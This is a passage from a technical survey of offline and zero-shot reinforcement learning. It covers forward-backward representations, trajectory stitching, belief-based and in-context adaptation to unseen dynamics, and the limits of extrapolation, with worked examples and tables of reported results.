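VC-FB improved on FB by about half with the small datasets but by only 4% with the full ones, where the policy's preferred actions are more likely to be in the data. By this measure, pessimism recovered about 30% of what FB lost when the data shrank. It helped least with data from random actions. Every method except CQL with the robot arm did poorly on 100,000 random transitions.

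VC-FB seems to have beaten MC-FB on small datasets because it is pessimistic about a wider range of tasks. MC-FB uses only recorded future states, and a small dataset contains few kinds of them. To check this, Jeen and colleagues restricted VC-FB to task vectors computed from recorded states, and its score fell to 108.

Both conservative variants also outperformed CQL agents trained on the task's own rewards, VC-FB by 20% and MC-FB by 11%. Learning for all rewards at once therefore does not have to reduce performance on any one of them. On D4RL datasets collected by agents pursuing a single task, however, FB reached 10% of CQL's score, and the conservative variants did much better than FB but still worse than CQL.

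### Simpler ways to learn the representation

Two methods from 2026 keep the learned policy's actions out of the training of the representation altogether.

One-step FB, from Zheng and colleagues, learns only the successor measure of the recorded behaviour. It takes the next action from the recording, and F no longer depends on z. At test time, the agent picks actions with a high F(s,a)·z_r, which is one step of policy improvement over the recorded behaviour. They designed it mainly because FB trains towards a moving target, since F determines the policies and the policies determine what F should be. In the three-state process, FB's successor measure ratios were still off by about 0.04 after 100,000 training steps. One-step FB reduced all its errors to below one millionth within 40,000 steps, though its target is easier because the policy never changes.

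One step of policy improvement may not be enough to find the best policy. Suppose an agent can take a guaranteed reward of 0.6 or go through a door, behind which one action earns 1 and the other earns 0. If the recorded agent chose at random behind the door, going through it has a value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so one-step FB takes the 0.6. The best policy goes through the door and takes the action that earns 1, for a value of 0.9.

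In practice, one-step FB still did better than FB in eight of ten groups of tasks. Its scores were 1.4 times as high on average, although the abstract gives the gain as 24%. The largest absolute gain was on a four-legged robot, from 246 to 645. Goal-reaching tasks were harder. In one set with a cube, one-step FB scored 3 and FB scored 2, while HILP, which learns distances between states, scored 30.

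An even simpler approach is to predict future states. Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, train an encoder φ that turns each state into a list of features, along with a model that predicts the features of the next few states from the recorded actions. Their method, RLDP, then freezes φ and uses its features to learn successor measures and policies.

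Prediction alone has a trivial solution, which is to give every state the same features. The researchers found that standard precautions prevented complete collapse, but the features of different states still became more alike during training. This matters because the agent can only handle rewards close to φ(s)·z for some z, and similar features leave fewer such rewards. RLDP therefore adds the term

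λ ‖E[φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ] − I‖²,

which is zero when the features are uncorrelated over the data and have equal average squares.

On 16 tasks with four simulated bodies, the average returns were 586 for RLDP, 580 for a more elaborate method called PSM, 576 for FB and 170 for an untrained encoder. The three trained methods are practically tied on average but differ widely on some tasks. For example, FB scored 977 at making a walker do flips, while RLDP scored 493. On six narrow D4RL tasks, RLDP did best on five. All methods in that test also used a penalty for departing from recorded actions, so RLDP's advantage probably comes from its representation. But the comparison did not include VC-FB or MC-FB, which address the same problem.

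### Reaching unseen goals

When the reward is a goal state, the agent can learn from unlabelled episodes. An episode that ended in cell x shows how to reach x, whatever the agent was trying to do. Hindsight relabelling uses this by replacing the original goal with a state that the agent reached later in the same episode.

*What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such agents can also reach goals outside the range of the data. In one task, a robot arm learned to push a box from recordings in which the box stayed on the right side of the table. It then had to push the box into, out of or within the left side. Of the 26 tasks, 17 had starting positions or goals outside the training range. The table shows average success rates.

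| Method | Goals like those in training | Unseen goals | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOAT (best version) | 91.2% | 70.9% | 78% |
| WGCSL | 88.1% | 62.1% | 70% |
| CQL with relabelled goals | 68.7% | 46.5% | 68% |
| Cloning with relabelled goals | 62.3% | 28.8% | 46% |
| Cloning | 59.5% | 21.7% | 36% |

WGCSL and the researchers' own method, GOAT, are forms of weighted imitation, which IQL also uses to train its policy.

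Yang and colleagues conclude that weighted imitation generalises better than pessimistic value learning because pessimism keeps the agent close to its data. A small test with a point moving in a plane supports this. The training goals were on the upper half of a circle, and CQL trained on clean expert data did not reach goals on the lower half. In the robot tasks, however, CQL kept about the same share of its success on unseen goals as WGCSL did. Most of CQL's disadvantage was already present on the training goals, much as it did badly on its own training levels in Procgen.

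Imitation also worked better with value estimates. Relabelling raised the success rate of behavioural cloning on unseen goals from 21.7% to 28.8%, and weighting the actions by their estimated values raised it to 53.1%. GOAT adds further weight where several value networks disagree, which tends to favour distant goals. This raised the success rate by another 4.5 percentage points.

The theory behind GOAT bounds the loss by 2r_max/(1−γ)² times a sum of terms, one of which measures the difference between the training and test distributions. If the two do not overlap, as with goals on opposite sides of a table, that term is 2. With γ = 0.9, the bound is then at least 400 r_max, although no policy can lose more than 10 r_max, so the theory cannot explain why the robot succeeded on the left, though it may suggest useful methods.

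A more likely explanation is that pushing a box works the same way everywhere on the table. In the test with the moving point, the best action depends only on the difference between the goal and the current position, so a network that learns this rule can reach any goal. The recordings do not show that the rule holds on the left, and the agent would fail if that side were sticky.

### Joining two recorded half-routes

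A goal can also be unfamiliar even if the data cover every part of the route to it. Stitching means combining parts of different recordings to get from a state to a goal when no single recording connects the two.

Suppose the T-maze has no exit and any cell can be the goal. The dataset has three recordings. In the first, the agent goes from B up to J and then right to R. In the second, it goes from B down to A. In the third, it goes from J left to L. The user asks an agent at B to go to L.

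A cloned policy learns which action to take for each pair of state and goal. At B, it has learned to go up for J and R and down for A. It has no example of going from B to L, so nothing in its training determines whether it goes up or down. If it reached J, it would turn left. A million more recordings of the same three kinds would not help, because B and L never occur in the same recording.

Q-learning can join the two halves. With L as the goal, going left at J has a value of 1. The first recording shows that going up from B leads to J, so going up has a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Nothing in the recordings leads from A to L, so a learner restricted to the data gives going down a value of 0 and goes up.

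*Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) defines the problem formally. Cloning the pooled recordings without goals produces a single averaged policy. At J, for instance, it goes left or right with equal probability, so it sometimes travels from B to L. The combinatorial gap is the difference between an agent's success on pairs of states that occur within a recording and its success on pairs that the averaged policy would connect.

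The gap is easy to overlook because the averaged policy visits the same states as the recorded agents, in the same proportions. Ghugare and colleagues found that even D4RL, a standard benchmark, does not test for it, because its supposedly unseen pairs of states and goals do occur together in the data. On new datasets without this flaw, the Decision Transformer and another supervised method failed to stitch trajectories together, even with abundant data.

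Their remedy is to change the goals in the training data. If a recording passes near a state that occurs in another recording, the algorithm uses a later state of the second recording as a new goal for the first. In the maze, the move from B to J would also become an example of starting towards L. This raised success by a factor of up to 2.5 across ten environments. But it needs a measure of which states are near each other, and in a maze two points on opposite sides of a thin wall may look close.

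A generative model can also supply the new goals. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) reports that adding these goals improved cloning on long routes made of many pieces. Without them, cloning had moderate success in small mazes and struggled in larger ones.

Another possibility is to change how the network represents goals. If L and J have similar representations, a policy that has learned to head from B toward J will also head toward L. Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues encourage this in *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) by training the network to predict the representation of a later state in the same recording. They pick the number of steps ahead at random, with the probability multiplied by γ for each additional step. Under certain assumptions, the representations then approximate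 the successor measure without bootstrapping.

Lawson and colleagues tested the method mostly on mazes in which each recording covers at most four cells and the test routes are longer. Average success rose from 26% for plain cloning to 35%. In a large maze with a simulated ant, it rose from 3% to 19%, but in a medium-sized maze seen through a camera, it rose only from 67% to 68%. They tried four strengths of the extra loss and reported the best for each environment. Plain cloning has no such setting, so the comparison somewhat favours their method. No method reached the most distant goals in a giant maze.

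A goal-reaching version of IQL can stitch in principle because it uses bootstrapping, but it averaged only 8% in these tests, well below plain cloning.

Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, question whether stitching requires bootstrapping. Recordings of realistic tasks rarely share an exact state, so any method must treat similar states alike to stitch recordings together. The researchers trained agents to move boxes on a grid, some with bootstrapping and others directly on the returns of whole episodes. Both kinds could stitch. Bootstrapping gave a slight advantage, but enlarging the value network helped much more. These agents collected their own data, so the result may not carry over to fixed recordings, where an agent cannot correct its errors by trying things out.

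Even with bootstrapping, stitching became unreliable as the number of boxes grew. In one experiment, agents learned to move boxes between adjacent quarters of the grid, then had to move them to the opposite quarter. An agent could do this in two familiar steps, but it might carry one box all the way while the others were still in the intermediate quarter. That arrangement never occurred in training, so the agent could reach a state it had not learned to handle.

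## Inferring an unknown environment from recent experience

A user can tell an agent which reward to pursue, but the agent often has to learn from the results of its own actions that a door is locked or that the wind has changed. A memoryless policy cannot use this evidence, because it chooses actions the same way whenever it is in the same state.

### Beliefs and the value of memory

A belief is a probability distribution over contexts, given what the agent has observed so far. At the start of an episode it equals p(c), the distribution that supplies the contexts. After each step, Bayes' rule updates it:

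b′(c) ∝ b(c) × P(s′, r | s, a, c).

The agent updates its belief by multiplying the probability of each context by the probability that this context would have produced the next state and reward it just observed, then rescaling the results to sum to 1. As Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar (2020) explain in *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration*, adding the belief to the state turns the problem back into an ordinary MDP. The agent therefore needs no memory beyond the current state and its belief.

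Environments v and w from the one-step example show how much memory can help. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 in v and 0 in w, action 3 gives 0 in v and 1 in w, and action 2 gives 0.75 in both. Suppose an episode now lasts ten steps, rewards are not discounted, and the agent sees each reward.

| Policy | Total in v | Total in w | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take action 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Always take action 2 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
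| Try action 1, and switch to action 3 if it pays nothing | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Take the best action, knowing the environment from the start | 10 | 10 | 10 |

No memoryless policy can average more than 7.5, because any mixture of the three actions earns at most 0.75 per step. The policy that switches does better because it can identify the environment from the first reward. Compared with taking action 2, trying action 1 first earns 0.25 less on average at the first step and 0.25 more at every later step. The two policies would therefore tie in a two-step episode, and trying action 1 is better in a longer one.

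Evidence is usually less conclusive. Suppose that actions that used to give a reward of 1 now do so with probability 0.8, and actions that used to give 0 now give 1 with probability 0.2. A reward of 1 from action 1 would raise the probability of v from 0.5 to 0.8, and a second would raise it to 0.94. If the agent could not see its rewards, it would learn nothing about which environment it was in, because v and w differ only in their rewards, and always taking action 2 would again be best.

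### What no amount of training can replace

An agent that knew its environment from the start would earn 10, so this agent earns 0.5 less because it has to find out which environment it is in. In a one-step episode, it would have no chance to find out. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL*, used the one-step case to prove that, without interaction, sometimes no policy can be nearly optimal in every environment.

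The example has M environments, each with one state and one step. In environment i, action i gives a reward of 1 and every other action gives 0. If environment i has probability pᵢ and the policy takes action i with probability qᵢ, the average reward is Σ pᵢqᵢ, which cannot exceed the largest pᵢ. An agent that knew the environment would get a reward of 1. When all environments are equally likely, the policy's average reward is therefore lower by at least (M−1)/M, which is 0.5 for two environments and 0.9 for ten.

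The loss is the same even if the agent knows the whole family exactly, so more training environments or more recordings cannot reduce it. Wang and colleagues cite this result to explain why they compare their algorithms with the best single policy rather than the best policy for each environment.

With repeated attempts, an agent can rule out one action per episode. If there are ten equally likely environments, it wastes 4.5 episodes on average and earns 1 in every episode after that. Ye and colleagues also studied how much earlier training can reduce such losses. For a family in which every combination of average rewards is possible, they proved that even exact knowledge of the distribution reduces the total loss by at most a factor of 16 as the number of episodes grows. Over a limited number of episodes, it can help much more. Their algorithm keeps a small set of policies that covers most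 environments and eliminates policies that earn less than expected. The bound on its loss does not depend on the number of states or actions.

In the family of v and w, earlier training helps a great deal because the training data narrow the possible environments to two. A single reward in the test environment is then enough to tell which one the agent is in.

### Telling environments apart in the recordings

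Dorfman and colleagues tried to learn this kind of behaviour from recordings alone. Their data are the complete training logs of ordinary agents that each learned one task. A recurrent network takes the history of an episode and outputs an approximate belief, given as the mean and spread of a vector that describes the environment. They attach this belief to every recorded state and run an off-policy algorithm such as Q-learning on the result.

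The recordings may not show how the environments differ. Suppose the T-maze's exit is closed, so both arms are dead ends, and a hidden goal in either L or R gives a reward of 1. The recorded agents have already learned where their goals are, so the agent in one environment always goes right and the agent in the other always goes left, and both get the reward. A single maze with rewards in both arms would produce the same recordings if one agent always went right and the other always went left.

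A network trained on these recordings can predict the reward's position perfectly from the direction the agent went. If the agent goes right in a new episode and finds nothing, the network would still predict that the reward is on the right, because its training data contains no unrewarded visits. Environment labels do not solve this, since neither set of recordings includes a visit to the unrewarded arm.

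Dorfman and colleagues call this problem MDP ambiguity. They prove that the data are unambiguous if, for every pair of environments, the two sets of recordings share a state and action for which the environments differ in reward or next state. They also offer two remedies for ambiguous data.

- Policy replaying runs the policy from each training environment in all the others. In the T-maze, the agent that always goes right would also visit the maze with its goal on the left, and the dataset would gain an unrewarded visit to R. This works in general because a policy behaves identically in two environments until it reaches a point where they differ, so it must reach that point in both.
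- Reward relabelling copies a recording from one environment and replaces its rewards with those of another. It needs no new recordings, but it works only if the environments differ in nothing but their rewards and the researcher knows the reward functions.

A user with a fixed dataset can apply only the second. If the dynamics differ, as when the position of a door varies, policy replaying is useful only to someone recording a new dataset.

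The experiments covered seven problems and measured rewards in the first few episodes of unseen tasks. In four problems, including a search for a goal hidden on a semicircle, the environments differ in only a few places, and the method did poorly without the remedies. In the other three, such as a point robot in varying wind, almost every transition reveals the difference, and the remedies had little effect.

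The variety of the recordings also mattered more than pessimism. When a simulated ant had to search the semicircle, the average return was 172 if the recorded agents had started from all over the area and 99 if they had always started from the same spot. Adding CQL, a pessimistic method, raised these returns to 176 and 112.

The trained ant walked along the semicircle until it found the goal, then went directly there in the next episode. Cloning the recorded agents would not have produced this search, because they had mostly walked straight to goals they already knew. Thompson sampling, a common alternative, draws one possible environment from the agent's belief and acts for a whole episode as if it were the true one, so the ant would walk to only one guessed position per episode. Dorfman and colleagues' agents did significantly better than agents using Thompson sampling, even though some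 of the latter had trained online.

### One representation for many dynamics

*Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) added an estimate of the environment to forward-backward (FB) representations so that one agent could handle both new rewards and new dynamics.

They first showed why ordinary FB fails on mixed dynamics. In a grid with walls and doors, the open doors vary between layouts, but the agent sees only its coordinates. From the same cell, the route to a goal may go left in one layout and right in another. Most task vectors led to the same, correct action in that cell when they trained FB on a single layout, but to different actions when they trained it on a mixture. FB had averaged futures that cannot occur together, much as merged data produce an average environment, and the resulting policy was poor even in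 the layouts that had supplied the data.

Their method, Belief-FB, works as follows.

1. A transformer reads the transitions of one recorded episode, without their order or rewards, and outputs a dynamics vector h.
2. Another network predicts each next state from the state, the action and h. Training both networks to reduce the prediction error puts information about the walls or the wind into h.
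3. FB then trains as before, except that its forward network also receives h. The backward network is the same for all environments.
4. At test time, an agent takes random actions in the new environment for about one episode. The transformer computes h from this trajectory, the reward function determines the task vector, and the policy needs no further training.

Environment labels are unnecessary, but all the transitions in an episode must come from the same environment.

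Rotation-FB also changes how training picks task vectors. Ordinary FB draws them from the whole sphere, so it has to use every part of the sphere for every layout. Rotation-FB draws them from a region around h, which groups the task vectors by dynamics and reduces interference between layouts. The regions need to be narrow enough not to overlap but wide enough to give each environment sufficient variety of behaviour.

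Bobrin and colleagues trained on 30 layouts of a four-room maze and tested on 20 new ones. They used the same split for a point mass in random mazes. For a simulated ant walking in wind, they trained on 16 wind directions and tested on four others, all from a quadrant with no training data. Higher scores are better, and the four-room maze scores are success rates.

| Method | Four rooms, training | Four rooms, new | Point mass, training | Point mass, new | Ant, training | Ant, new |
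|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −190 | 250 |
| FB | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 390 | 250 |
| HILP | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 410 | 410 |
| FB with an environment number | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 780 | 50 |
| Belief-FB | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 680 | 550 |
| Rotation-FB | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 740 | 640 |

The version of FB that receives an environment number is the most informative control. In the training layouts of the four-room maze, the number raises the success rate from 0.25 to 0.90, so most of FB's failure there comes from not knowing the layout. In a new layout, the number gives no information about the layout, and the success rate falls to 0.10. Rotation-FB does slightly worse than this version in the training layouts, but it builds its description of the environment from observed transitions, so the description still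 works in a new layout.

These gains depend on an exploratory trajectory from the test environment, which neither FB nor HILP can use. "Zero-shot" here means that no weights change, whereas Kirk and colleagues use a definition of zero-shot policy transfer that rules out prior data from the test environment. Results were poor when the transformer received less than a full episode of 100 steps, and longer trajectories brought no further benefit. Bobrin and colleagues warn that random exploration may miss crucial states in more complex environments.

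With about a million transitions in every dataset, Belief-FB also improved rapidly as the number of layouts increased to about 25, but further layouts added less than 3%.

The theory assumes coverage, meaning that the states and actions an agent may start from in the test environment also occur in the training data. Under this assumption, Bobrin and colleagues derive a bound of the same form as the one for ordinary FB, with the error split into an approximation error and an estimation error. But coverage does not constrain where an action leads. A new layout can satisfy the assumption because all its cells appear in other layouts, even if it has a wall where every training layout had a door. Both errors also refer to the training environments, so the evidence that the method works in new ones comes from the experiments.

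Their datasets largely avoid the ambiguity that Dorfman and colleagues describe. In the four-room maze, random policies visited almost every cell of every layout, so differences between recordings come from the walls and not from the agents' behavior. The ant recordings came from trained agents, but wind affects nearly every step. Recordings of experts that go straight to the nearest door would be a harder test.

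### Questions that the data leave open

An offline agent can benefit from memory even if all its recordings come from one environment. In *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022) give the example of an agent that learns to drive across a city from recordings that mostly follow the main roads. A few recordings suggest that a side street is faster. A pessimistic agent avoids the side street because few recordings cover it, while an agent that ignores the uncertainty takes it and may get stuck.

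Suppose a driver can take the main road, which takes 30 minutes, or a side street, which takes 20 if it is clear and 60 if it is not, with equal probability. Always taking the side street and staying on it averages 40 minutes. If turning back at the first sign of trouble makes the whole trip 35 minutes, trying the side street first averages 27.5. Changing the degree of pessimism cannot produce this behaviour, because it only changes which road a memoryless policy takes.

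The driver faces an epistemic POMDP, for which the best policy generally uses memory. To approximate that policy, Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm, APE-V, trains several value functions on the same data and treats each as a hypothesis about the environment. The policy receives the current state and a weight for each hypothesis. During training the weights are random, so that the policy learns what to do under any belief. At test time they start equal, and after every step the agent multiplies each weight by

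exp(−δ²), where δ = Q(s,a) − (r + γQ(s′,a′)),

and rescales them. A value function whose predictions do not fit what just happened loses influence.

For example, suppose an agent in an unfamiliar T-maze has two value functions. The first is correct if the exit is on the right, and it gives going right at J a value of 1. The second is correct if the exit is on the left, and it gives going right a value of 0.81, since the agent could still come back. The agent goes right and meets a dead end. If the first function gives the dead end a value of 0, its error is 1 and its weight falls by a factor of 0.37, while the second function has no error. The weights are now 0.27 and 0.73. The weighted values at J are 0.95 for going left and 0.86 for going right, so the agent tries the left arm next.

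Ghosh and colleagues tested this on Procgen mazes, using recordings of the agent at every location in the training mazes. The table shows the share of mazes solved, averaged over four runs.

| Method | New mazes, 200 for training | New mazes, 1,000 for training |
|---|---|---|
| One value function | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| Several value functions, used pessimistically | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| APE-V | 0.31 | 0.79 |

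All three methods solved between 92% and 97% of the training mazes. In new mazes, pessimism did not help. Adaptation helped a little, but with 1,000 training mazes the difference was no larger than the standard deviation between runs. Adding 800 training mazes raised the success rate by about 0.5 with every method. On the D4RL tasks, adaptation brought only minor gains. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to the datasets, which do not leave several plausible strategies to choose between.

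### In-context reinforcement learning

APE-V calculates its weights explicitly, but a transformer can learn to use recent experience without a separate belief. In-context reinforcement learning trains a network on recordings from many tasks and then keeps its parameters fixed. At test time, the network receives the latest actions and rewards as input, and its behaviour changes as this input grows. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) distinguishes this approach from ordinary offline learning by its goal of solving unseen tasks rather than the tasks that supplied the data.

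One common approach is the decision-pretrained transformer (DPT). In the version that *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) examines, each training example pairs a list of past actions and rewards from one task with the best action for that task. The network learns to predict the best action from the list. If it does this perfectly, its output is the probability that each action is best, given that list.

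In the family of v and w, a perfect DPT would start by giving probabilities of 0.5 to action 1, 0 to action 2 and 0.5 to action 3. One reward would then identify the environment. An agent that samples its actions from DPT's probabilities would average 9.5 over ten steps, as much as the best possible policy. In a one-step episode, however, it would average 0.5, while action 2 would average 0.75. Like Thompson sampling, it never takes action 2, because action 2 is not the best action in either environment.

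DPT also requires the best action for every training task, which recordings rarely include. The method in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* instead copies recorded actions, giving more weight to those it estimates are better than usual for the task. It matched DPT in many of the tests.

*From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) trains a transformer to estimate Q-values from the history. If the estimates are correct, the agent can choose the better first action in both ten-step and one-step episodes. At the first of ten steps, action 1 is worth 9.5, while taking action 2 first and exploring afterwards is worth 9.25. In a one-step episode, action 2 is worth 0.75 and action 1 only 0.5. The same network trains on all the tasks, but the history in each training example must come from a single task. If a history combined recordings from v and w, action 1 might give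 a reward of 1 and then 0, which cannot happen in either environment.

How well such models do on unseen tasks depends partly on what information they are given about each task. *Vintix II* (2026) gave one model a few expert demonstrations of each new task, and the model then achieved between 78% and 102% of the demonstrator's score in four domains, including driving and building energy control. Demonstrations are much more informative than the random trajectory that Belief-FB uses, because they show what to do as well as how the environment responds. The same study also ran the model on 46 unseen tasks with no initial information, so it had to gather its own evidence.

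### Training a policy to adapt

Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that whenever an agent will be able to learn from later experience, offline training should prepare it to do so. They call the result an adaptive policy prior. It needs memory, and it must try uncertain actions and correct itself when they fail.

Ni and colleagues object that pessimism can remove options the agent will need later. An agent that always takes action 2 in v or w never finds out which environment it is in. But caution doesn't necessarily favour always taking action 2. Over ten steps, that earns 7.5, whereas trying action 1 and switching if necessary earns at least 9 in either environment. If an unrewarded action ended the episode, however, action 2 would be the better choice, because trying action 1 would earn 10 in v and 0 in w,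 an average of 5. Ni and colleagues accept that some pessimism may still be necessary, and that relaxing it brings back the overestimated values it was designed to prevent.

They list four ways to adapt after offline training: use the history as input, plan ahead with a model, update the weights temporarily, or continue training online. By their standard, agents like FB adapt only passively, because someone else supplies the samples that identify the task. Belief-FB also infers the dynamics, but it still relies on random exploration rather than choosing what to investigate.

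This is a position paper and reports no experiments. One of its practical proposals is to score agents over several consecutive episodes in each test environment and report the return of every episode. These returns would show whether an agent improved from 0.4 to 0.8 or earned 0.6 throughout. Ni and colleagues say that suitable tests are generally lacking, and name Mediratta and colleagues' benchmark as one of only two notable exceptions.

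### Recent tests on held-out dynamics

*Cross-Controller Transfer via In-Context Behavior Adaptation* (2026) tested robot policies on controllers that were left out of the training data entirely. A controller is the software that turns a policy's commands into movement, so the same command may have different effects under different controllers. On the unseen controllers, a policy trained on the pooled data succeeded in 17.5% of attempts, and one that also received a summary of recent interaction succeeded in 50.3%. When the type of controller was familiar but its stiffness and damping settings were not, the success rates were 28.5% and 52.0%.

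Adding relabelled data without the summary lowered success to 15.0% with unseen controllers and 23.5% with unseen settings. Without the summary, the data contained conflicting actions for inputs that looked the same, and adding more such data could not resolve the conflict.

In *Scaling to Adapt*, Yan, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested the predictions of world models rather than policies. They trained the models in grid worlds with hidden rules that could rotate the agent's commands or make it bounce off walls. In one experiment, each training environment had one unusual rule, and each test environment combined two. With its weights fixed, the model predicted the next state more accurately when it also received random transitions from the test environment as context.

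Context from a different layout with the same rules also helped, but the benefit depended on keeping each action paired with its actual outcome. The model therefore seems to use information about the rules rather than just recognise a familiar layout. Context also became more useful with more training. The accuracy gain from 256 transitions grew by 34.5 percentage points in one grid world and 75.7 in the other between the smallest and largest computing budgets.

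Better predictions did not always improve navigation. In the first grid world, the largest budgets reduced the training loss but worsened navigation under unseen combinations of rules. Yan and colleagues found that part of the gap between prediction and navigation came from the planner, which misjudged how far a predicted state was from the goal. Part of the decline remained when they gave the planner exact distances, and they suspect this was due to overfitting to the training combinations.

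A small benefit from context may also mean that the test left the model little to infer. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, give the example of a hidden wind that blows an agent across a grid. After a while the agent's position reveals the wind's direction, so even a memoryless model can predict the next step well. They measured what they call the predictive headroom, which is how much a model's prediction of the next state from the current state and action would improve if it were also given the context.

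| What varies | All contexts equally likely in every state | States and contexts as they occur in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Wind in a grid | 0.871 | 0.077 |
| Probability that an action fails | 0.062 | 0.055 |
| Corner that attracts a moving point | 1.006 | 0.109 |

In the wind and attractor problems, the dynamics differ greatly between environments, but the agent's state reveals most of the difference. When the action's failure probability varies, the dynamics hardly differ. Moving the agent to a random position and direction every two steps raised the headroom in the wind problem from 0.078 to 0.723, because two steps were too few for the agent's position to reveal the wind.

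Low headroom could explain why a method with memory gains little on some benchmark, but not a large gain such as the rise from 0.15 to 0.61 in Bobrin and colleagues' new four-room layouts. The measure also covers only the next step, while an agent looking for a way out may need to know that a door is locked long before it gets there. Another limitation is that all of Smirnov and colleagues' data came from random actions.

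## Dynamics outside the range of the training data

An agent with memory may work out within a few steps that its load is unusually heavy, but this is little use if no recording shows how the robot moves with such a load. Wang and colleagues' proven guarantees for unseen environments don't apply here, because they require the test and training environments to come from the same distribution.

### Between, beyond and entirely new

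If a robot's recordings cover loads of 0 to 10 kg, a 5 kg load is interpolation and a 20 kg load is extrapolation. A door that locks behind the robot is a new mechanism, so it can't be described as a larger or smaller load.

*On Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning* compares interpolation with extrapolation. It trains agents on simulated robots with 0.5 and 1.5 times their usual mass and damping, then tests them at 1.0 times (interpolation) and 2.0 times (extrapolation). Both test values are 0.5 away from the nearest training value. A memoryless forward-backward (FB) agent matched an agent trained for the test dynamics in two of three environments at 1.0, but in none at 2.0.

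Unfamiliar environments can also fall either above or below the familiar range. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests agents in familiar environments with 0.66 to 1.52 times the normal mass or friction, and in unfamiliar ones with either 0.44 to 0.53 or 1.95 to 2.25 times. An agent that has only learned to push harder might succeed at the high values but fail at the low ones.

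Context from the test environment helped Yan and colleagues' world models predict the effects of new combinations of familiar rules, but not the effects of a new rule. For unseen pairs of familiar rules, providing 256 transitions as context raised a model's accuracy from 31.6% to 69.3%. Similar context also raised overall accuracy under an unfamiliar rule, a gate that blocks horizontal movement in some rows, but accuracy on the blocked moves fell because the model often predicted that the agent would pass through the gate.

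### Two worlds with the same recordings

No learning method can solve extrapolation in general, as a simple example shows. Suppose a delivery robot can either climb a ramp, receiving a reward of 1 if it reaches the top and 0 if it stalls, or take a longer level route, which always gives a reward of 0.6. The training data contains a million recordings at total weights up to 10 kg, and every attempt at the ramp succeeded. The robot's total weight is now 20 kg.

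The motor might cope with 20 kg, or it might stall above 15 kg. The recordings would be the same in both cases, so a learning method would produce the same policy. If that policy takes the ramp with probability p at 20 kg, its loss relative to the best policy for each case is 0.4(1 − p) if the motor copes and 0.6p if it stalls. Both losses are 0.24 at p = 0.4, and any other p makes one of them larger.

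No method can therefore guarantee a loss below 0.24, however many recordings it has. Giving the robot its own weight as an input does not change this limit. Trying the ramp would settle the question, but only if a stalled robot could turn back.

The argument applies to interpolation too. If the recordings include weights of 4 and 6 kg but none in between, they are consistent with a motor that fails only at 5 kg. Interpolation is usually safer because such a motor is implausible, but this is an assumption about motors that the data don't establish.

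Several kinds of assumption would remove the loss at 20 kg.

- **Smoothness.** If the ramp's success rate falls by at most 0.02 per extra kilogram, it is at least 0.8 at 20 kg, so the robot should climb. If the rate can fall by 0.05 per kilogram, the lower limit is 0.5 and the choice is open again. The same assumption guarantees a rate of 0.95 at 5 kg, because there are recordings close by.
- **Known physics.** An engineer who knows the motor's maximum force and the slope of the ramp can calculate whether it will stall.
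- **Shared causal structure.** If stalling depends only on the force pulling the robot down the slope, recordings of a 10 kg robot on a ramp with twice the gradient (measured as rise per metre of ramp) show what happens at 20 kg.
- **A bound on the change.** If the user knows that the success rate has changed by at most 0.3, it is at least 0.7, and the robot should climb.

Methods can build in the first two. *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026) trains a network to represent each environment as a point, placing environments with similar dynamics close together. The points for different body masses formed a smooth arc, and the points for unseen masses extended it. This lets the agent recognise that a body is heavier than any it has encountered, which the paper calls a prerequisite for controlling the robot in that environment, but it would not reveal a sudden stall at 15 kg.

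Models built on known physics have a different weakness in that their equations may be too crude. In *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* (2025), models that learned from data had trouble predicting temperatures when a heater ran in unfamiliar patterns. A purely physical model predicted poorly, with about the same accuracy inside and outside the training range.

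### Similar environments can still be hard

Smoothness suggests that generalisation should be easy if environments are similar enough. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) show in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* that how similar the environments must be depends on episode length.

They start from a classical result, the simulation lemma. Suppose that two environments' rewards differ by at most ξ_R for any state and action, and their dynamics by at most ξ_T in total variation distance. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and an episode has H steps, then the return of any policy differs between the environments by at most

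H(ξ_R + ξ_T).

With 100 steps, identical rewards and a dynamics difference of 0.0001, the bound is 0.01, so a policy that is good in one environment is also good in the other. If the difference is 0.01, the bound is 1, which is too loose to show whether the policy transfers.

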